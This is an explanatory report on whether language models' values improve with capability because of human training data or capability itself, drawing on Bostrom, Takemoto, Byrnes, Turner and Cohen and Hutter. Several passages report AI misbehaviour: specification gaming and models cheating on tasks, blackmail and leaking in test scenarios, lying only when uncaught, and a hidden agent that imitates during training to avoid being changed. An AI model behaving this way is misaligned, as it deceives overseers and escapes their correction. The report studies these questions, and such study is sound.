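# AI Trained Without Human Data: Does Capability or Human Data Explain the Values of Language Models?

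## The claim under test and the systems compared

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from human writing. Some other AI systems learn without human examples. AlphaZero, a program that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, reached a superhuman level at chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Researchers have also bred simulated agents over many generations by keeping the ones that score best. All these methods can produce very capable systems, but the systems seem to differ in how they behave. A stronger version of AlphaZero just plays better chess, while more capable language models often behave more in line with human values than weaker ones do. This report calls this tendency in language models capability–values coupling.

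The link between capability and good values matters because people draw conclusions from it about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Metatrends' newsletter essay *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* presents the improvement of moral judgment with model size as part of a consistent pattern across research programmes, and its title states the conclusion. If greater intelligence does bring good values, one of the main worries about very capable AI becomes much weaker. But language models have grown more capable while also learning from enormous amounts of human text, and either could explain their values. Systems that learned without human data can help separate these explanations. They form a contrast class, a group of cases that lack the suspected cause, which lets us check whether the effect is also missing.

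"Human data" here means records of human behaviour or writing used as training examples. The rules of chess and a scoring rule that an engineer writes are not human data, although both are forms of human influence.

### Possible minds and likely minds

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives the standard formulation of the view that intelligence need not bring good values, and names it the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. One of these agents is highly intelligent but aims only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

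Bostrom uses "intelligence" in that sentence to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition lets him answer the oldest objection to the thesis, that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and feel moved to do it. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them acts on them, an agent could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be very good at planning.

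Bostrom allows some exceptions, which he regards as minor. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. His cases include agents that could physically exist as well as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that is useless in practice.

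All of this concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. How often a given way of building AI will produce each combination is a separate question. Bostrom notes in a footnote that most combinations are logically possible, but that this does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, humane or otherwise. The possibility claim is that for almost any pair of an intelligence level and a goal, some agent could have both. The tendency claim is about what share of the capable systems produced by a particular training method have humane goals. The possibility claim could be true whether that share was 99 per cent or zero.

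People confuse the two claims partly because Bostrom made a forecast of the second kind in the same paper. He wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as computing digits of pi, than one with a human-like set of values. This forecast does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, and language models are some evidence against it, since their developers obtained something that at least resembles human values well before anyone built a general-purpose AI whose goal was to count grains of sand. Bostrom also noted that an artificial mind made directly from a human template might inherit the template's motives. He had in mind the detailed copying of a brain, which a language model is not, but the idea of inheritance applies to language models in a looser sense.

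### What has been measured in language models

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of the coupling. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto gave up to 10,000 of these dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the age of the people at risk, their number, their social status and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto computed how much changing it shifted the model's choice on average, with the other factors held constant. This gives nine numbers per model, and the distance D between them and the corresponding nine numbers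 for humans measures disagreement.

Larger models sat closer to people. The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.73, where −1 would mean that every larger model was closer than every smaller one. The fitted relation was

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

with S the number of parameters. The exponent is small: ten times the parameters multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, so the model moves 21 per cent closer. Size accounted for half the variation. Adding a model's release date to the analysis did not improve the fit, which would seem to count against the idea that newer training methods do the work, but Takemoto warns that 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, too short a span to see much.

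The shrinking distance is to human judgments, including whatever weight people give to a pedestrian's social status or physical fitness, and few would call that weighting a virtue. Parameter count is also only a stand-in for capability, and Takemoto had to take it from published estimates for the commercial models.

A second measurement compares models from one company, OpenAI. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of them against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. They used 596 short conversations, and an automated grader judged each reply. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 80 for o3, 82 for GPT-5 Instant and 89 for GPT-5 Thinking, then fell slightly, to 84 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe point out that some of the rise was to be expected, because the Model Spec changed after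 OpenAI trained the older models. They also credit deliberate work across the company on safety, factuality and instruction following, so the rise is weak evidence that capability alone would have improved compliance.

Insiders and commentators accept the pattern, with reservations. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that models become "more aligned" across several measures as they become more capable, though not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. However, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 21 models on exam-style knowledge and on whether they refrained from blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional office scenarios, and found a correlation of −0.44, meaning that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. This result may not extend far beyond those models, since another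 correlation in the same study, between two safety tests, looked strong with seven models but vanished with 18.

The evidence on honesty is also mixed. *Smarter models lie less* compares scores on MASK, a test of lying, with scores on three capability tests and reports correlations of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.15, the last with a margin of error that easily includes zero. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports that MASK's creators found no correlation between honesty and general capability. The same paper tests 24 models on 904 scenarios in which behaving well has a downside, and its scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how much the developer matters. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model scored 3.77 and its two smaller ones 3.32 and 3.31, as expected if behaviour improves with capability. Among Mistral's three models, the one named Large scored worst, at 2.92, which was also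 the lowest score of all 24. Current models also differ widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists two models released within a week of each other in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen did so in 18.6 per cent.

The coupling may also be partly an artefact of the tests. Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a better score may only mean a more capable model. They called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Capability does not seem to explain all the variation, however. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared 14 models and found that 39 per cent of the differences in how well they met the study's measure of task alignment was independent of capability.

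So the result to explain is a moderate tendency, stronger on some measures than on others, with conspicuous exceptions. This result bears only on the tendency claim. Every model in these studies was made in roughly the same way: a neural network was fitted to human text, then adjusted by a company that wanted customers to like it. Even a perfect correlation among these models would show only that this process rarely produces something like the sand-counting planner of 2012, not that such a planner is impossible.

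### Four kinds of training

Imitation learning is where language models begin. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and show the network the beginning of a passage. The network gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the probability given to the token that the human writer in fact used, and computes a penalty, the loss:

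loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

Every token in the text adds to the loss. A token adds 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the network gave it 0.01 (using natural logarithms). The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To generate text with the trained network, a program draws a token from the network's predictions, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to predict the next one. This produces a continuation that a person could plausibly have written.

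The formula doesn't include truth or kindness. Any human values the network absorbs come from people's writing, which also contains their spite and mistakes. A network at this stage is called a base model. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, examined 63 base models and found that reasoning and truthfulness traded off against each other in small ones but rose together in larger ones. The change came at roughly 3.5 billion parameters, though this estimate is loose and the threshold shifts with the quality of the training text. Something like the coupling may therefore exist before any later training. To make chatbots, developers train these networks further on example answers and with rewards. Takemoto mostly tested these finished models because base models answer conversational questions unreliably.

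Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. An agent observes its situation, chooses an action according to its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions), and receives a number, the reward. Then the situation changes and it chooses again. Training searches for the policy that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

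Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. In a common family of methods, the agent tries actions, and the training program makes those that led to more reward than expected more likely and the rest less likely.

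Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned it reward, whereas imitation makes it more likely to do what a person did. The rewarded actions may be ones that no person has ever taken or wanted. When the reward doesn't match what its designers intended, agents often exploit the mismatch, a failure known as specification gaming.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the agent practises against, or alongside, copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero uses it. A single network takes a board position and outputs a list **p** of probabilities, one for each legal move, and a number v that estimates the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's parameters start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

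Before each move the program searches. It plays out many imaginary continuations, favouring moves that it has tried seldom so far, that the network considers likely and that lead to positions with a high estimated value. How often it ended up trying each move yields a second list of probabilities, **π**. Because the search has looked ahead, **π** is usually a better guide than the network's first impression **p**. The program picks its move from **π**, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game is over and the rules supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The network then learns from the finished game by reducing

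l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the first impression **p** towards the searched list **π**. The third keeps the parameters θ from growing too large, and c sets its strength. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives better targets for further training.

The second term has the same mathematical form as the language-model loss. Both penalise a network for giving low probability to a target. In a language model the target is the token that a person wrote, while in AlphaZero it is the set of moves that the program's own search preferred, which involves no human data.

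After four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on handcrafted human knowledge. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero had discovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings by itself and played them often. An AI's resemblance to humans therefore need not come from human data, because the task itself can lead both to the same behaviour. AlphaZero's capability was narrow, though. The team trained a separate network for each of three games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi (Japanese chess) cannot play Go well.

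Finally, evolution works on a population of networks. A researcher might start with a hundred networks whose parameters differ at random. Each one controls an agent in a simulated world for a while, and a fitness function scores it, perhaps by the distance it walked or the food it gathered. The program keeps the twenty best networks and deletes the others. It refills the population with copies of the survivors, changing the copies' parameters slightly at random and sometimes mixing the parameters of two parents, then repeats the process. After thousands of rounds, the agents can be very good at whatever the fitness function measures. An individual agent doesn't need to learn anything during its run, and it gets no feedback on what it should have done.

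Evolved agents are an interesting part of the comparison group because people came about in a broadly similar way. Bostrom thought it would be unsurprising for an evolved intelligent alien to care about food, injury and its offspring, and for one from a social species to be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. If humanlike motives can arise without human data, evolution among agents that must live with one another seems a promising place to look for them.

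### From a contrast to a cause

The argument to be tested is that human data causes the values of language models to improve with capability. Its evidence is that language models, which are trained on human data, seem to show this improvement, while game-playing, reward-trained and evolved agents, which are trained without human data, seem not to.

John Stuart Mill described this pattern of reasoning in *A System of Logic* (1843) and called it the method of difference. Take one case in which something happens and another in which it does not. If the two are alike in every circumstance but one, and that one is present only where the thing happens, then it is the cause, or a necessary part of the cause. Laid out for the present question:

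| | Language models | Agents without human data |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | ranges from low to high | ranges from low to high |
| Human data | present | absent |
| All other circumstances | the same, by assumption | the same, by assumption |
| Capability–values coupling | often found | apparently absent |

Mill's phrase about a necessary part of the cause matters here because human data could hardly produce the coupling alone. The coupling is a relation between capability and values, so capability has to grow as well. Even a successful argument would leave capability with a role, since it would show that growing capability improves values when human data is present but not when it is absent.

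The third row is where the trouble lies. Write b for the slope of the coupling, meaning how much a system's score for good values rises with each unit of capability, and suppose for simplicity that the influences on it just add up. Then

b(with human data) − b(without) = effect of human data + effect of every other difference between the groups

We can interpret the left side as the effect of human data only if the last term is zero. The left side is also hard to measure. Researchers have estimated rough slopes for language models, but for most agents trained without human data they have only examples of great skill with no sign of human-like aims. They can't estimate a slope from a single very strong chess program, because a slope requires at least two data points.

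An experiment would meet Mill's condition if it trained two learners on the same task, with the same kind of network and the same amount of training, and gave human examples to only one of them. The groups in the table did not come from such an experiment. Language models use language, handle thousands of subjects, and have developers who deliberately train them to behave well, whereas AlphaZero only plays board games, where it has no opportunity to be honest or cruel.

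## The case that human data explains the coupling

A contrast between groups that differ in many ways is more persuasive if someone can explain how the suspected cause would produce the effect. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes such an explanation in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. He argues that language models behave decently because they get their abilities by imitating people. He expects more powerful systems to need another source of ability, and to be ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it. By ruthless, he means that a system would lie, cheat or steal whenever it gained by doing so, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

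### The argument

Byrnes's reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. An AI that achieves impressive things must have some way of finding actions that work.
2. Only two ways succeed in practice: searching for actions that bring about desired outcomes, and imitating people.
3. Search is ruthless by default.
4. Imitation carries over human restraint.
5. Imitation cannot go far beyond what people have already done.

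Superintelligence would therefore have to rely on search, and would be ruthless by default.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An AI that founded a company and ran it for years could not have done so by acting at random, because almost all sequences of actions would fail to produce a working company. Something must have selected the rare sequences that succeed.

Byrnes calls the search method consequentialism, by which he means a way of choosing actions rather than the moral theory. The AI has something that amounts to desires about the future, and it looks for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms both work this way. They find whatever scores best, regardless of whether people would accept the means. Byrnes thinks such algorithms turn mild objectives into harsh ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the probability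 that the human is happy, which forcible drugging might achieve. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He cites the experience of people who built such agents in the 2010s and watched them game their specifications.

An imitator, by contrast, predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. Most people are not ruthless, so an AI that imitates them well is not ruthless either.

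Byrnes concludes from these premises that AI will develop in one of two ways. Language models may continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI eventually will. Or developers may find a way to push language models far past human data, which he thinks they can only do by adding search. He expects the first, but thinks both lead to AI that is ruthless by default.

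"By default" allows for exceptions. He thinks people are also driven by reward and planning, yet most of them are not ruthless, which he attributes to evolved social instincts. He thinks programmers could probably give an AI something equivalent, but nobody yet knows how.

Readers challenged the claim that there are only two methods. Byrnes conceded that ordinary programming can also do impressive things, but he doubts that it leads to superintelligence. Natural selection is a very slow search for whatever reproduces, so evolution is not a third method. Mixtures are a more serious problem, because a system can imitate people for most of its decisions and search over the rest. Dividing methods into two kinds gives little guidance on how much search makes such a system ruthless.

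The conclusion also concerns only whether a system is ruthless, while explaining the coupling requires a reason for values to change as capability increases. For a system that works by imitation, becoming more capable largely means predicting people more accurately. A better predictor of human writing will usually also be better at predicting what people approve of, and its answers will move towards theirs. This fits well with Takemoto's finding that larger models are closer to human judgments about car crashes. If this account is right, the coupling should weaken, and might reverse, where extra capability comes from reward instead of imitation.

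### How prediction becomes behaviour

In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why he considers imitation in language models so unusual. In pretraining, developers fit a network to human text, which only teaches it to predict what somebody wrote next. When a program prints those predictions, they become the model's own actions, so the model can write as people do without having to want to.

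Brains can't turn predictions into actions so directly. When you listen to someone talk, your brain predicts sounds, but when you talk, it sends commands to your larynx and tongue, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes holds that they do it because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward signals in the brain. This would explain why human imitation is selective. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

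The difference affects what a learner can pick up from watching decent people. Suppose an agent with no social instincts sees a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. This gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. In the same way, watching kind people would teach it facts about kindness without making it kind. A pretrained language model reproduces the behaviour directly, without first needing a reason to.

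Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, instead emphasises the similarity between brains and language models. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that both get most of their thinking ability from learning to predict incoming data, and that a little reinforcement learning steers it in useful directions. He and Byrnes could both be right, since Pope is describing where knowledge comes from and Byrnes what turns it into action. But if Pope is right about the brain, people are an example of how a lot of prediction and some reward can produce mostly decent results, and developers now train language models in much the same proportions.

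How much of a language model's ability comes from imitation? Byrnes says 99 per cent, and supports this with an example that he describes as somewhat made up. Suppose a prompt asks for a difficult proof. A network with random parameters would produce a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 per cent, and training on automatically checkable tasks to 30 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the three stages contribute

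log₁₀(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) = 47, log₁₀(10⁻² / 10⁻³) = 1, log₁₀(0.3 / 10⁻²) ≈ 1.5

Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of about 49.5 powers of ten, or 95 per cent. The figures are invented, so the difference between 95 and 99 per cent hardly matters. The choice of scale matters more, because counting in powers of ten gives the last stage only 3 per cent of the total, even though that stage makes the model thirty times as likely to solve the problem. Most of the 47 comes from learning to write English at all, since a random network prints gibberish.

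A contribution that is small on this scale can also make a large difference to character. Picking one pattern of behaviour out of thirty takes about five bits (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9), a tiny fraction of what pretraining supplies. Nearly all of a model's ability could come from imitation, while later training determined which of many humanlike characters people meet. Byrnes himself describes the later stages as favouring some learned patterns over others.

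Byrnes uses this picture to explain why today's models seem nice and why he expects the niceness to fade. A pretrained model's behaviour includes some lasting niceness, some niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and a lot that is grumpy or incoherent. In human writing, lasting niceness is far more common than the treacherous kind. Training on people's approval removes much of the grumpiness but rewards both kinds of niceness equally, so their ratio stays the same. Training on task success reinforces whatever works, including lying and cheating when the checks are faulty. Byrnes expects this stage to worsen the ratio, though better checks might reduce the damage.

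### Whether reward-trained agents want reward

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that "reward is not the optimization target". The premise that search is ruthless is often stated as the claim that a reward-trained agent will want its reward and do anything to get it, and Turner thought this claim was mistaken about what reward does. An agent that earned reward for eating pizza, for example, might be offered a choice between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. Turner calls the agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward, and he expected that most reward-trained agents would not do so reliably.

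The mathematics of training helps to show why. In the simplest version of the methods he had in mind, the training program changes the network's parameters θ after an action by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that would make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. The reward R is only a multiplier. It determines how strongly the program reinforces what the agent just did, and the agent need never observe it.

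Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, training doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button. A more intelligent robot might later realise that it could press the button itself. It might also realise that doing so would train it to press the button and leave rubbish lying around. If it cared about tidying, that would give it a reason not to press the button.

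Shard theory, which Pope helped develop, extends this into a general account of values. It holds that a learner picks up many separate desires, each active in the situations that shaped it, and that these need not add up to a single objective the learner pursues everywhere. Pope points out that developers trained GPT-4 to reduce its prediction loss, but GPT-4 does not have that as a goal. He also doubts that developers could give an AI any goal they liked, and he distrusts the intuitions behind the orthogonality thesis because people formed them by introspection before they knew how deep learning behaves. This is a reasonable doubt about which goals training tends to produce, but it does not refute Bostrom's claim about which agents are possible.

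AlphaZero looks like an exception to Turner's rule, because it searches for winning moves while it plays. One contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* quotes the rule by which its predecessor, AlphaGo, chose moves during search:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + u(s, a)]

Q is the average estimated result of the positions that follow move a, and u is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. The rule for choosing moves therefore includes an estimate of future reward. In an earlier exchange, Turner maintained that reward is not AlphaZero's target either. He argued that most of its strength comes from the network's learned evaluations, which may track things that used to accompany reward, such as capturing pieces. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that with enough search the program reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine the true result and errors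 in the network's estimates stop mattering. He added that Go and chess programs of this type give up pieces or territory when ahead to make a narrow win safer, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

Branwen's argument seems stronger, since AlphaZero's training keeps moving those evaluations towards the actual result. But the case can't settle the pizza question, because in chess the program can get the reward for winning only by winning.

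Branwen also gave an example in which the method from the equation above produces an agent that follows reward. A machine has two levers, and only one is good at any time. If that is the left lever, a network that receives no input learns to pull it. If someone then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its habit. The same method can also train a network that has a memory and sees the rewards it has received, over many swaps. Once training has ended, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then changes over, because it has learned to work out from its rewards when a swap has probably happened.

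The five could come from the odds of a swap. If the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 1,000, five failures multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not. A simple training method can therefore produce an agent that tracks reward and acts to get more of it, so Turner's claim cannot hold for every agent trained this way.

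This argument may hold less well for language models than for the agents Turner first had in mind. In 2025 he acknowledged he had overlooked that language models have already read about rewards, tests and graders before reward training begins. They can therefore think about what a grader will reward from early on, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that pursuing reward is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, and a comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that training across varied tasks may favour this goal because the same habit works in all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that an OpenAI model increasingly sided with its grader as reward training went on, though the test does not show whether the model valued reward for its own sake. Still, this complicates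 the idea that human data only restrains a model, because that data teaches it what a grader is as well as how decent people behave.

Byrnes's premise does not depend on agents wanting reward itself, since a robot that would do anything to get rubbish into bins would also be ruthless. Turner's argument matters most for the shift from "it's bad to lie" to "it's bad to get caught lying". Training can only penalise lies that somebody detects. If reward strengthens whatever produced the honest answers, training could produce an honest agent, but an agent that pursues reward does just as well by lying undetected.

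In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes gave a reason to expect the second outcome. A ruthless agent that is clever enough can notice and copy whatever an honest agent does to earn reward, so reward training is at best neutral between them. One reader objected that keeping up a pretence is not worth the effort when chances to cheat are rare and punishment is severe, and that an AI's overseers can inspect its behaviour far more closely than people can inspect each other's. Byrnes answered that a superintelligence could work out what its overseers were looking for. Even if it could, reward training does not favour either of two characters that earn equal reward, so the starting point matters a great deal. The premise is therefore more plausible for agents trained from random parameters, which start with no human character, than for language models with some reward training on top, which start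 with many.

### Whether imitation copies aims

A network could reproduce what people write without sharing any of their aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, made this objection in *GPTs are predictors, not imitators* (2023). Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist reporting an experiment copies down the result, but a network predicting the next number in the report must work out what the experiment would have shown. It must do this for millions of writers, none of whom it resembles. The machinery that does this may be quite unlike a human mind, since two networks with the same outputs get the same training loss whatever happens inside them.

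In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that when a language model does something competent, the main reason is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. He thinks models also acquire humanlike desires and habits, because these underlie the behaviour being imitated. He admits that "similar" needs qualification. Users can trick models into behaviour that no ordinary person would show, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats, and much of the training text is fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people behave. He still considers imitation the right starting point. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers some support for this view. It argues that because models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, those concepts are more likely to shape their motivations, although a model could understand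 honesty without caring about it.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person, whereas training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one.

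Cohen and Hutter then take up six arguments for the contrary view, two of which they trace to Yudkowsky. The later one, from 2023, is that an imitator must contain something that can plan in order to predict people who plan, and that a planner might discover that controlling humanity would help it. They answer that the imitator has to simulate human planning, which is often a bit lazy and stops well short of using every available resource. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. The planning part might work out which emails to send to get some computers manufactured, but nothing happens until somebody sends them, and the argument includes no reason to think the planning part could do so itself. Many AI agents do send emails today, but the whole imitator produces the text, and training has pushed that text towards what a person would write.

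Another of the six comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019). A network might contain a hidden agent that imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network would also need a part that computes what a person would do, and the agent's only useful job during training would be to pass on that part's answer. Since the agent doesn't make the predictions more accurate, training should gradually remove it or put its parameters to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, but it gives a reason to think that imitation favours networks without hidden aims.

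Cohen and Hutter's opening argument is weaker for a powerful imitator in an unfamiliar position. Nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so the training data does not show what a person would do with it, and some people would surely abuse it. Their conclusion also covers only extinction. A faithful imitator could still flatter, bully or commit fraud, because people do. Cohen and Hutter support a limited form of Byrnes's premise, that imitation carries over the ordinary human reluctance to do catastrophic things.

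Nor does their reassurance extend to imitators that developers then train with rewards. A common safeguard is to penalise the trained policy π for moving away from the policy π₀ that the developers fitted to human text, so that π₀ serves as a human anchor. Training then maximises

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL measures how far π's choices diverge from the anchor's, and β sets the price of diverging. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the two were joined by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in arguing that this is unreliable when the anchor is a predictor. A predictor is uncertain what people would do in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. An agent that always takes an action to which the anchor gives a probability of 0.001 pays a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9, multiplied by β. If the reward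 is large enough, the agent gains by paying it. The restraint that comes from imitation can thus be real and still give way under enough pressure from reward.

### How far imitation can go

The either/or depends on the last premise, that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people have done. To test it, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a comparable position went from the Stone Age to modern industry with no outside help, but he thinks present kinds of language models could not do the same.

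Byrnes gives his reasons in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training text, then gave the trained model a textbook on the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model could not develop the subject further. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person learns these ideas in order over weeks, and their brain changes as they learn. A language model's parameters stay fixed. Information also passes through a limited number of layers for each token the model writes, and he thinks there are too few layers for that many dependent steps.

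One commenter replied that a model can write its conclusions down. An idea that emerges in the last layer becomes text, which then becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass starts further along. Byrnes answered that such notes amount to a longer textbook, which the model must again work through from the beginning. The commenter thought that models could learn to write notes suited to how they process text, and neither persuaded the other.

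Developers could instead let the models keep updating their parameters on what they discover. Byrnes says this would require some test of which ideas are worth keeping, or mistakes would build on mistakes. That test would act as an objective, and after enough updates it would have shaped the system more than human text had. Another reader proposed continuing character training throughout, so that its share of the training never shrinks to nothing. This is a sensible reply to the claim that good character must be diluted, but nobody has shown that it would work over such a long period.

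Byrnes wrote in February 2026 that language models at the time could not do open-ended invention. By September, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down, Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Simon Willison, the work took about 88 hours and 130 billion tokens of output, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs establish that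 no procedure using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

No human text contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to copy. AI systems have gone beyond human data if that means reaching results that people had sought for decades without finding. Byrnes's sealed box is a harder test, because it requires whole new fields, each built on the last, with no human input. People had posed these problems and developed most of the surrounding mathematics. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's researchers also carried key ideas between groups of agents. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. So the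 results don't refute the strongest form of the premise, but they make it much harder to defend than it was in February.

They make the second possibility Byrnes described more pressing, that developers will push language models themselves past human data. He had expected the danger to come from a kind of AI that had not yet been invented. If he is right that only search can go far beyond human work, then search already contributes a good deal to systems built on language models, and the restraint those systems took from human text is under pressure now. If their results came mostly from imitation, his premise about its limits is wrong, and he loses his main reason for thinking that superintelligence must be ruthless.

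We can't tell from the proofs alone which it was. Mathematics suits search unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. Running a pure imitator many times and keeping whatever passes the check is itself a kind of search. Keeping the best of n attempts adds at most log₂ n bits of selection, so a million attempts add at most about 20 bits, compared with about 156 from pretraining in Byrnes's made-up example. A system like this could prove new theorems while almost everything it wrote remained humanlike.

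Byrnes has said what would make him doubt his view. He might be confused if reward training produced results that the pretrained model would essentially never reach (a probability of something like 10⁻¹⁰⁰, however cleverly one sampled from it) and the model remained decent. He would probably be confused if a model's private reasoning turned into strings that resembled no language and the model still behaved well. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reward from random parameters, without any human text, and the model was not ruthless.

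## The case that capability itself shapes values

Some philosophers think enough intelligence leads an agent towards good aims whatever it learned from, so they would be less surprised than Byrnes by a decent AI that had never seen human text. Intelligent agents might discover moral truths, find that cooperation benefits them, or come to represent the world, including what people value, as people do. These ideas lead to different predictions about agents that learn without human data, and a chess or Go program can test hardly any of those predictions.

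### Moral knowledge

Immanuel Kant held that a more rational being sees more clearly what is right and is more strongly moved to do it. David Hume held the opposing view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without an existing desire. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, a great increase in intelligence should make an agent much more moral. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects as unrealistic the idea that intelligence and values are completely separate. It traces that idea to classical decision theory, which treats what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables.

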